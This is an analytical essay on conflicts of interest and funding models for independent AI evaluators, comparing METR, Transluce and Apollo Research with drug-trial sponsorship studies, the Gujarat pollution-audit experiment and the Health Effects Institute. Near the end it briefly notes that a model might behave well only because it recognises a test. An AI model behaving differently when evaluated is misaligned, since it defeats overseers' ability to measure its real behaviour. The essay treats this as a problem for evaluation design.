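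The percentages don't show how many people donated or how much came from former employees, and both affect the risk. Fifty engineers who each gave a little would be unlikely to all take offense and stop giving at once, whereas one founder could withdraw the whole 32%. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the company when they gave. This would exclude someone who left Anthropic in May with $20m in shares and donated in June, although that person would have the same financial interest as a current employee with those shares.

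Transluce deserves credit for publishing figures that few readers could have worked out. It also promises to disclose, alongside each set of results, whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. But its policy doesn't cap this funding. FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10%, and Transluce could adopt a similar cap that included gifts from current and recent employees, though it might need a few years to find other donors.

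Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should model themselves on established industries and generally charge a fair market rate. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it won't accept other grants or investments from an organisation it tests or expects to test, so it doesn't risk losing a donation over its findings.

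| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | Refuses them | Allows them but had charged none by November 2026 | Generally charges market rates |
| Gifts from AI companies | Has accepted none | Allows them but received none in 2025 | Refuses them from companies it tests or expects to test |
| Gifts from their employees | Refuses them | 38% of revenue in 2025 | — |
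| Free computing or tokens | Accepts them | Allows them and discloses their use in its research | — |
| Staff with shares in the company under test | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Removes anyone with a significant interest | Removes anyone it considers to have a financial interest |

Apollo's rule on grants is harder to apply to pooled funds. Within weeks of publishing the rule, Apollo won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which AI companies had contributed. Apollo could reasonably argue that the fund also had philanthropic donors and that no single company could withdraw the money. But a reader of the rule probably wouldn't expect the grant, so the policy should mention pooled funds.

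None of the three approaches removes every financial conflict. METR's approach would work best for an organisation that publishes verdicts on named companies, provided donors will cover its costs. Apollo's could support many more evaluators, but each would need to keep its paying customers.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on donors whose wealth grows with the company's value. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. Their money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences respectively, which together gave roughly $445m to AI safety in 2025. METR, which declines donations from Anthropic's employees, lists Schmidt Sciences and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support.

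In his November post, Bak-Coleman argues that this pattern undermines the Forum's claim to independence. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". He anticipates the objection that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions.

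Moving shares to a charity reduces the donor's conflict of interest, because the donor can no longer spend the profit, but the charity still has more to give away if the company does well. Suppose a foundation has $1bn, of which 40% is in Anthropic shares, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. A harsh report that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost the foundation $40m and reduce its annual giving by $2m. An evaluator that received 2% of the foundation's grants would lose $40,000 a year, less than a fifth of one researcher's salary.

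An evaluator has little financial reason to protect its donor's share price. The bigger risk is in which evaluators the donor chooses to fund. A donor who invested in Anthropic because he thought it safer than its rivals will probably find researchers who agree with him more convincing. Even if he never asks anyone to change a sentence, most of the evaluators with enough money to do serious work could end up sharing his view. Disclosing his shares would alert readers to this, but correcting it would require funding from other donors.

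The comparison with oil and tobacco companies is only partly fair. Bak-Coleman links to the World Health Organization's statement on the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the tobacco company Philip Morris funded directly. METR's donors are at least one step removed from the AI companies, and some of them, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, have no obvious stake in AI. Tallinn was funding research on the dangers of AI long before Anthropic existed. Even so, most people would want to know that the field's three main philanthropic funders got their money from men who backed one of the main companies it studies.

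Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. The general rule on relevant conflicts might apply here too, but an evaluator may not know enough about a donor's investments to disclose them. It could ask every donor who provides more than 5% of its income whether the donor, or the donor's foundation, owns more than $1m of shares in a frontier company, and publish the answers without the exact amounts. A few donors might refuse and give their money elsewhere.

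### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is both a charity and the organisation that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation would hold a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130bn. On those figures, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $1.3bn, more than three times what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety that year.

The Foundation could easily become the largest donor in the field. It has a charitable mission and could make unrestricted grants with no say over the results, but its wealth comes mostly from one company's shares, and it appoints that company's directors. An evaluator that depended on its grants would be testing the product of the company whose shares funded them, even if the grants officer never spoke to anyone there.

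Transluce's policy defines "AI developer" to include any affiliated organisation governed by substantially the same people, such as the OpenAI Foundation. A grant from the Foundation would therefore appear in Transluce's accounts as money from a developer. METR says on its funding page that it has accepted nothing from AI companies, but it doesn't say whether it counts the Foundation as one. METR should decide this before the Foundation offers it money, because refusing would be harder once there was an offer.

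The Foundation would do less harm by funding general safety research, as OpenAI did with its cash gift to the Alignment Project. If it wanted to support evaluators, it could give an existing grantmaker several years of funding at once and leave all the decisions to that grantmaker. It could also sell some of its OpenAI shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, though a charity set up to control OpenAI is unlikely to sell most of them.

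### Staff who change sides

Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, for example, spent seven years at OpenAI before leaving in October 2024. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which is working on standards for AI auditing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Page Hedley runs Guidelight, another member of the Forum, and has worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

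Former employees may be too kind to old colleagues, or too harsh if they left after an argument. They may also own shares. AEF-1's checklist covers none of this, because its employment question is limited to people who work for the company or a direct competitor "simultaneously". Bak-Coleman is right that this is a glaring omission. The scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests relevant if they occurred within the previous 48 months.

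His three examples include Luke Hewitt and Tom Cunningham. Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to OpenAI's published document on the safety of GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his previous job. Under the *PNAS* rule, he would have to disclose it until 2029.

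The third example is the most serious. While METR was assessing how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No", which was literally correct. However, Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, where METR disclosed the conflict even though the checklist did not require it to.

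In its assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's work was accelerating. KSL reported this shortly before the company's share sale, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The unfavourable finding is some reassurance, but nobody knows what a team without the job-seeker would have written. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment, and many would.

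An evaluator who begins job talks with a company should tell their manager immediately and stop evaluating that company the same day. If the talks fail, the evaluator could return to that work after a few months. An organization such as METR might lose a useful team member at a bad time, but the rule is easy to follow and leaves people free to change jobs.

Under American law, an accounting firm generally can't audit a client for a year if a member of its audit team takes a very senior finance job there. A similar rule for AI evaluators would hurt the public as much as the evaluator, because few organisations could take over METR's work at Anthropic. A company could also get rid of an awkward evaluator by hiring one of the evaluator's staff.

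Secondments, in which one organisation temporarily posts an employee to another, cause a more obvious conflict. If Larkfield lends an engineer to a public laboratory for a year, Larkfield still pays her, decides her next promotion and expects her back. AEF-1's question covers this, since she works for both at once. But the question is part of the requirement to disclose conflicts, so an evaluator could answer "yes", explain the arrangement and let her test Larkfield's model.

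The laboratory should bar her from evaluating Larkfield or its competitors. She could still do useful work, such as building software that runs thousands of tests reliably. Her agreement should forbid her from reporting unpublished results to Larkfield and give only the laboratory the right to end the posting. Ideally, the laboratory would pay her salary, although it would probably have to pay less than Larkfield does.

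People posted in the other direction need protection too. METR's six employees with office space at Anthropic remain on METR's payroll, but they will get to know the people whose work they assess, and Anthropic can see which of them it would like to hire. METR could rotate them every six months or so, but their replacements would need time to learn Anthropic's systems, and METR might well decide that rotation wasn't worth the lost expertise.

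### Company directors on advisory boards

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board and on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps fund. He is well qualified for both positions. He has published influential research on breaking AI models' safeguards and chairs the OpenAI committee that oversees safety. A fund that wants companies to use its results can learn a lot from him.

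Kolter would have a conflict of interest even if he owned no OpenAI shares, because as a director he has a legal duty to OpenAI, which selling shares would not end. Suppose the fund's advisers discussed whether the next round of funding should pay for alignment methods, which OpenAI could use, or for studies of why companies release models too early. Kolter might sincerely favour alignment methods, but nobody could tell whether he would have done so without his position at OpenAI. He would also learn the fund's plans before OpenAI's competitors did.

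The Alignment Project has some protection against conflicts of interest because its advisers don't make the final awards. Nothing suggests that the adviser with ties to OpenAI has steered money towards the company's interests. The government named him publicly as an adviser, so anyone can look up his other positions.

Since disclosure is therefore not the problem, the next step would be for Kolter to stand aside. The American heart specialists let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. That works for a panel that votes, but it would achieve little on an advisory board, where members have influence mainly through what they say. Kolter should leave the room when the board discusses research on OpenAI or its competitors, or how to divide money between alignment and evaluation. He could still answer technical questions in writing,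 and UK AISI could publish his answers.

Barring company directors from the board would be simpler. A fund that mostly supports general alignment research would probably lose good advice this way. But it would be the right rule for a body that chooses which models to test or decides whether to publish the results, because a director would have to leave the room for most of the meeting anyway. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which plans to draw its scientific advisers partly from industry, will have to decide which kind of body it is. It could appoint scientists from companies that haven't contributed, or company scientists who aren't directors, but either group might still own shares.

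### Are there enough people without ties?

Bak-Coleman reports only one response from the evaluators. People involved in the Forum read his November post and referred him to AEF-1. The referral didn't answer his point about donors, and it gave him the material for his second post.

Few people can judge a frontier AI company's safety claims without having worked at such a company or alongside people who have, so a team with no ties to the industry could easily miss the main danger. Even UK AISI, which has no donors, recruited its technical leaders from AI companies.

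A shortage of qualified staff is a good reason to hire former employees of AI companies, but it doesn't justify letting them assess their old employers. The number of staff a restriction would exclude depends on how widely it applies. Suppose the hypothetical Berkeley laboratory has nine researchers and engineers, and four of them left AI companies within the past four years, each from a different one. If the laboratory barred people only from testing their former employers, eight of the nine could work on an evaluation of any one of those companies. If it also barred them from testing direct competitors, as the heart specialists' approach might suggest, only five could, because the four companies all compete with each other.

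The laboratory could bar a researcher who spent four years at OpenAI from evaluating OpenAI's models but still let them evaluate competitors' models, if it disclosed the former job and had someone without that tie check the conclusions. A researcher who currently holds shares in a developer should be barred from evaluating both that developer and its competitors, because shares, unlike past employment, can be sold. The laboratory could make the sale a condition of employment and allow a year for it, during which the new employee would work on methods or open models.

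A shortage of qualified people is an even weaker excuse for not disclosing conflicts, because METR could have added a sentence about Cunningham's time at OpenAI without losing any of his work. The Forum could add questions to AEF-1 about jobs and consulting in the past four years, talks about future jobs, close relatives, stakes in competitors, and the holdings of major donors. These would cover most of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found.

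The public may not trust evaluators who have many ties to the AI industry, however honestly they disclose them, and a long list of disclosures might even reduce trust. The evaluators would need some colleagues from other fields, such as people who have inspected banks or investigated aircraft accidents. These colleagues would need time to learn about AI, but they probably have no personal ties to companies such as OpenAI, and they already know how to question a company more powerful than they are.

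## Whether sponsors change findings, and ways of paying that weaken the effect

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the belief that money and personal ties change what researchers report. Studies of drug trials and pollution audits support that belief, and an experiment in India found that changing how auditors were hired, paid and checked made them far more honest. There is much less evidence about AI evaluators.

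A sponsor can affect which questions researchers ask, what results they get and how they describe those results. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company, pays for an evaluation of its next model. If the model is bad at hacking but good at manipulation, and Larkfield pays only for a test of hacking, it has influenced the question. If the evaluator gives the model ten minutes for a task that it could finish in an hour, the result will make the model look less dangerous than it is. And if the model breaks into one computer system in five, the evaluator might report "limited" hacking ability, which affects only the description.

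Readers can correct a misleading description of results if the report includes the figures. A weak test is harder to spot, and if a test was never run, readers have no results to check.

### Drug and device trials

The best-known evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared studies sponsored by drug or device makers with studies that had other sponsors. The search for papers ended in 2015.

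| Outcome | How often it occurred in company-sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

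Company-sponsored studies were more likely to find that a product worked and to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would, and if half of the others reached favourable conclusions, 67% of the sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. If the conclusions matched the results in 90% of the other studies, they would match in only about 75% of the sponsored ones. This suggests that sponsorship affects how studies describe their results as well as the results themselves, though the comparison of conclusions with results draws on only six papers.

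In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong. A company that spends heavily on a trial usually has some reason to think its drug works, so its trials might succeed more often even if everyone involved were honest. Lundh and colleagues themselves rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality, and the evidence on conclusions as low.

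Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. The two groups of studies did about equally well on most of the standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, and company-sponsored studies did better on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). Any bias must therefore come from something the checks miss. Medical Xpress lists several possibilities, including how sponsors frame the question, analyse the data and "spin" the conclusions. An AI evaluator could similarly meet every condition in a standard such as AEF-1 and still choose a test the model was bound to pass.

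The Cochrane review's evidence is weakest on harm, which is what AI evaluators mostly look for. Only four papers compared findings about harm, and the estimate is so uncertain that sponsored studies might report favourable results anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies. The review also covers only studies that researchers carried out, so it can't measure how many awkward questions they never studied.

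### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Pollution audits resemble AI evaluations more than drug trials do, because an auditor checks the conduct of one company, which usually wants a clean report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new audit system in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India.

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required the dirtier plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, required its teams to requalify every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

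Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

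- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to retake a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

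The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges retook readings at a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors, so the researchers could see how honestly auditors reported under the ordinary system.

Auditing in the ordinary system was dishonest. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% were over it.

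| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means 75% to 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the last two rows show that some auditors still made up convenient numbers.

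In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when a random draw had assigned them to a plant than when the plant had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Screening evaluators only for competence or good character would not address this problem, because the same firms behaved differently depending on who could hire them again.

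Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

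The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose only from about 57% to 60%, which may be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It issued closure notices or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over, so plants just above the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

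The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that over a longer period the auditors might have begun to collude with the people who checked them.

### How much was due to pooled payment?

This experiment can't show which part of the new rules made the difference. Every plant under them got a randomly assigned auditor, pooled payment and the checks together, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The results are therefore evidence for the whole package, not for a pooled fund alone.

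Pooled payment would probably do little alone, because if plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would get more work. Without checks, a randomly assigned auditor could still invent readings without visiting the plant, or take a bribe. Higher pay without checks would probably have increased dishonest auditors' profits.

Two findings suggest that the checks and rewards helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. There is also weaker evidence that auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants outside the new rules. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all the plants under the new rules at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

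### The Health Effects Institute

Gujarat's new rules were a two-year experiment, but the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston non-profit that funds research on air pollution and health, has used joint funding for over 45 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry founded it in 1980, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The EPA regulates vehicle emissions, so the two founders often had opposite interests in the results.

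The Health Effects Institute (HEI) separates its sponsors' money from the science in several steps, according to a presentation by the institute. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board. The board appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition, and the Review Committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary on it. HEI publishes every result, positive or negative, with the commentary.

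In 2025 the Health Effects Institute's Research Committee had 11 members and its Review Committee had nine. All of them worked at universities, and nobody sat on both committees (Health Effects Institute [HEI], 2025). The separation matters because scientists who chose a study might be reluctant to admit that it had gone badly. The separate review is also fairly cheap, costing about $403,000 in the year to June 2025, equal to 8% of the $4.8m that HEI spent on the studies. Administration cost another $1.9m, about 12% of all spending.

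HEI's most famous project was its reanalysis of two large American studies, the Harvard Six Cities Study and one by the American Cancer Society. Both had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the government had based its 1997 air-quality standards on them. Industry groups and some legislators doubted the findings. HEI says its reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the findings while keeping the participants' data private.

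The vehicle manufacturers didn't welcome that answer, but they kept funding HEI. The EPA did welcome it, so the episode doesn't show that HEI could displease both sponsors at once and keep its funding. HEI rarely has to displease both, because their interests are opposed. A jointly funded AI institute would have less of this protection, because a government that hopes for growth from the AI industry may want the same reassuring answer as the companies.

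HEI has also had to show that its research is relevant and cost-effective. Scientists who choose their own studies may produce careful work that a regulator can't use. Only six years after HEI's founding, Congress asked its auditors at GAO to examine both of these questions as well as the research's credibility, and GAO reported in *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

A newer programme, HEI Energy, uses the same two-committee structure to study oil and gas production. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside the EPA, and states that the sponsors have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the research. HEI scientists reviewed 25 studies of people's health near gas wells and concluded that the studies were too limited to show whether the wells did harm. The Marcellus Shale Coalition, a gas industry group, publicised this as a rebuff to "anti-energy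 activists". The review may have been fair, but an interested party can easily present an inconclusive finding as evidence that there is no problem. An AI evaluator that can't reach a conclusion should therefore explain why in the first paragraph of its report.

The sponsors can also still change HEI's work by changing what they pay for:

| Year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3m | $2.2m |
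| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4m | $5.1m |
| Industry contributions | $5.3m | $5.3m |
| HEI's net assets at the end of the year | $8.4m | $5.9m |

*Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (Greenbaum, 2012), testimony to Congress by HEI's president at the time, described the funding from the EPA and industry as "joint and balanced". In 2025 industry paid HEI more than twice as much as the EPA's air pollution grants did, although some of the industry money may have been for energy research. HEI drew on its reserves to keep spending on its main air programme almost unchanged, at about $8.5m, but it can't do that for many years. HigherGov, a website that collects records of American public grants, lists an EPA award towards HEI's plan for 2025 to 2030, so the EPA has not withdrawn. But a sponsor that wanted less research on a subject could send less money for it without interfering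 with either committee.

### Is there direct evidence from AI?

Most of the public evidence about AI evaluators measures their ties to AI companies, such as the share of Transluce's revenue that came from employees of those companies. These ties create an opportunity for bias, but to show that they changed findings, someone would have to compare the results of evaluators with and without such ties on similar models.

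Individual cases can't settle the matter either. For instance, METR's criticism of Anthropic might have been harsher if one of its evaluators hadn't been discussing a job there.

Advocates of reform therefore use evidence from other fields. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, rely on the collapse of the energy company Enron and on research into financial auditing. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. These comparisons are sensible but are not evidence about AI.

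Very likely, nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on evaluators of frontier AI. The companies decide who may test their unreleased models, so nobody has been able to assign evaluators at random. Comparing published reports would be easier, but the results would be hard to interpret. If paid evaluators found fewer faults than unpaid ones, the reason could be that they were less honest or less skilled, or that the companies gave them less time.

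A better study would give the same version of a model to two evaluators, one picked by the company and one drawn at random by an outside body. Even this would take years to produce a clear answer, because if four companies each released three models a year, there would be only 12 comparisons a year. Suppose the randomly drawn evaluators found a serious fault in eight of the 12 models, and the company's evaluators found one in only five of them. The gap of three models would look suspicious but could easily be luck. By contrast, the researchers in Gujarat could compare more than 1,100 pairs of readings.

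### Five ways to pay for evaluations

| | Who bears the cost | Stability | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can withhold the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The company under test | One contract at a time | The company | The company |
| Unpaid evaluation | The evaluator's donors | As long as the grants last | The company, which decides whom to admit | The donors |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Several companies, perhaps with donors | Until the companies' commitments end | The fund | Any contributor, when its commitment ends |
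| Compulsory levy | All companies that the law covers | High while the law stands | The body that the law names | The legislature |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Depends on the budget | A government institute or ministry | Ministers or legislators |

Direct fees are closest to the system that failed in Gujarat. They are easy to arrange and cost the public nothing, but the evaluator's next contract depends on the customer. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Gujarat also shows that competition for customers can push the price below the cost of doing the work properly. A rule that fees can't depend on the result, such as Apollo Research's, doesn't solve either problem, though a fixed price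 would help with underpricing.

Even if evaluators charge no fee, the company still chooses which one to use. Unpaid evaluation also uses philanthropic money that could pay for research no company would support. METR can refuse fees because its donors are generous, but if every evaluator did the same, donors would be subsidising product tests for some of the world's richest companies.

In a pooled fund, the evaluator's pay does not depend on any single report, but a company that dislikes the reports can still leave. If five companies each paid $10m a year and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator. The fund could reduce the threat by collecting three years' money in advance. A company that left after one year would already have paid for the next two, and the managers would have time to replace it.

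A compulsory levy removes the threat that an individual company will withdraw its funding, since a company that stopped paying would break the law. The companies could still lobby together for a lower rate. Because there are so few of them, the income could also be unsteady. If one company accounted for 40% of the spending on which the levy was based and then halved that spending, the levy would bring in 20% less. The body receiving the money would therefore need a reserve. It would also need a legal right to test the companies' models, because the levy alone would not give it access to them.

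Governments already fund UK AISI and CAISI, so the institutes don't rely on the companies for money, but they are open to political interference, as CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests. A levy would have the same weakness if it funded the same institutes. Using it to fund several evaluators outside government instead would make it harder for ministers to silence all of them.

The cost of the tests should hardly affect the choice between a levy and a voluntary fund. A $1m evaluation would be a serious expense for a small non-profit but a trivial one for a frontier company. Setting up a levy would, however, take far more political effort than starting a voluntary fund, which the companies could do within months.

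### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary pool called the AI Assessment Fund, modeled on the German TÜV, a group of technical inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV.

Frontier companies would pay into the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company could contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, the leading companies were each investing between $19bn and $100bn, so each would have paid roughly $10m to $50m. Koivula and Tlaie compare these payments with the audit fees of large American companies. The smallest payment would roughly equal the entire existing AI Safety Fund. Five companies paying $10m each could support almost eleven laboratories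 like the hypothetical one in Berkeley, so the supply of qualified evaluators might limit the fund before money did.

Setting contributions by capital spending would stop a company from offering more money to gain influence, as Sematech's fixed formula did. But a company that rents its computers from a cloud provider may record little capital spending, so the formula should count rented computing too. Otherwise, some of the most important developers would pay far less than their share.

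| | Gujarat experiment | Health Effects Institute | AI Assessment Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator or researcher | A random draw | The Research Committee | The fund |
| Who pays | A central pool | The EPA and industry | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists |
| Who checks the work | Engineering colleges, which retook 20% of readings | The Review Committee, which examines every study | A second person, but the proposal includes no independent retest |
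| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | — | None proposed |
| What happens to the results | They go to a regulator with power to close plants | HEI publishes all of them | Future standards would decide |

Under the proposal, the company would no longer choose its evaluator, which is the most important change from direct fees. The proposal also includes safeguards such as entry requirements for evaluators, approved methods and the rotation of evaluators between companies. Gujarat's old system had entry requirements and rotation, but almost a third of readings were still false passes. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. That would help against open pressure, but an evaluator who expected to benefit from leniency would have no reason to use it.

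The largest omission is an independent check on the evaluators. The fund could pick one in five finished evaluations at random and pay a second team to repeat part of each. If it bought 20 evaluations a year at $1m each, and each repeat cost half as much, the checks would add $2m, or 10%, to the annual cost. It could also copy HEI by asking a committee that had no part in choosing the evaluators to publish a comment on each report.

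Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, should convene the founding members and provide the first money, and an independent non-profit should then run the fund. They cite the AI Safety Fund's original arrangement with the Meridian Institute as a precedent, but that arrangement ended with the Forum in charge. HEI's founders gave the EPA a say in choosing the board from the start. Without a public member, an AI fund would have no one with an interest in bad news, apart from any philanthropists who joined.

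### Why AI is a harder case

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor could lose any one plant without much harm. Only a few companies build frontier models, and some tests may have only three or four qualified evaluators, one of whom may have a conflict of interest while another is busy. A random draw among the rest would stop the company from picking its favourite. But the evaluators would know that they would deal with the same company again within months, and if it controlled their access, they would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

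The fund could deal with this by requiring member companies to admit whichever evaluator it sent, though a voluntary member could still resign. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about three in ten plants submitted none in each year of the experiment. The researchers suspected that these included the dirtiest plants in the ordinary system. The fund could at least make such gaps visible by publishing the names of companies that refused an evaluation.

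Changing evaluators frequently would also take more time in AI. An auditor can sample waste water at an unfamiliar factory in a day, while METR's staff need time to learn how Anthropic's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for fields such as financial auditing, where it takes a while to learn a client's books. A fund could assign an evaluator to a company for two or three years and then draw another. Some friendships could form, but the company would still have no say over who came next.

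Accuracy is also harder to judge in AI evaluation. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for most dangers, and two honest teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do. If the fund paid a bonus for agreeing with the second team, evaluators might avoid unusual tests that the second team was unlikely to repeat. It would be safer to withhold payment only for invented or badly recorded results, and leave differences of judgement to the review committee.

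AI is easier to check than pollution in one respect. Waste water changes from day to day, so a second sample never measures quite the same thing, but a company can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can rerun the recorded tests on it months later. Rerunning the tests would catch an evaluator who made up figures, but not one who chose weak tests. It also wouldn't help if the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, much as a plant that knew the date of an audit could run its pollution controls only on that day.

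Finally, honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at plants whose operators feared the regulator. American companies have no legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and a private fund would have even less authority. But customers, investors and insurers could react to a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that undergo rigorous evaluations, though they admit that the largest AI risks are difficult to insure. All three groups would need to see the results, so companies should agree to publication before they know what the first evaluation will find.
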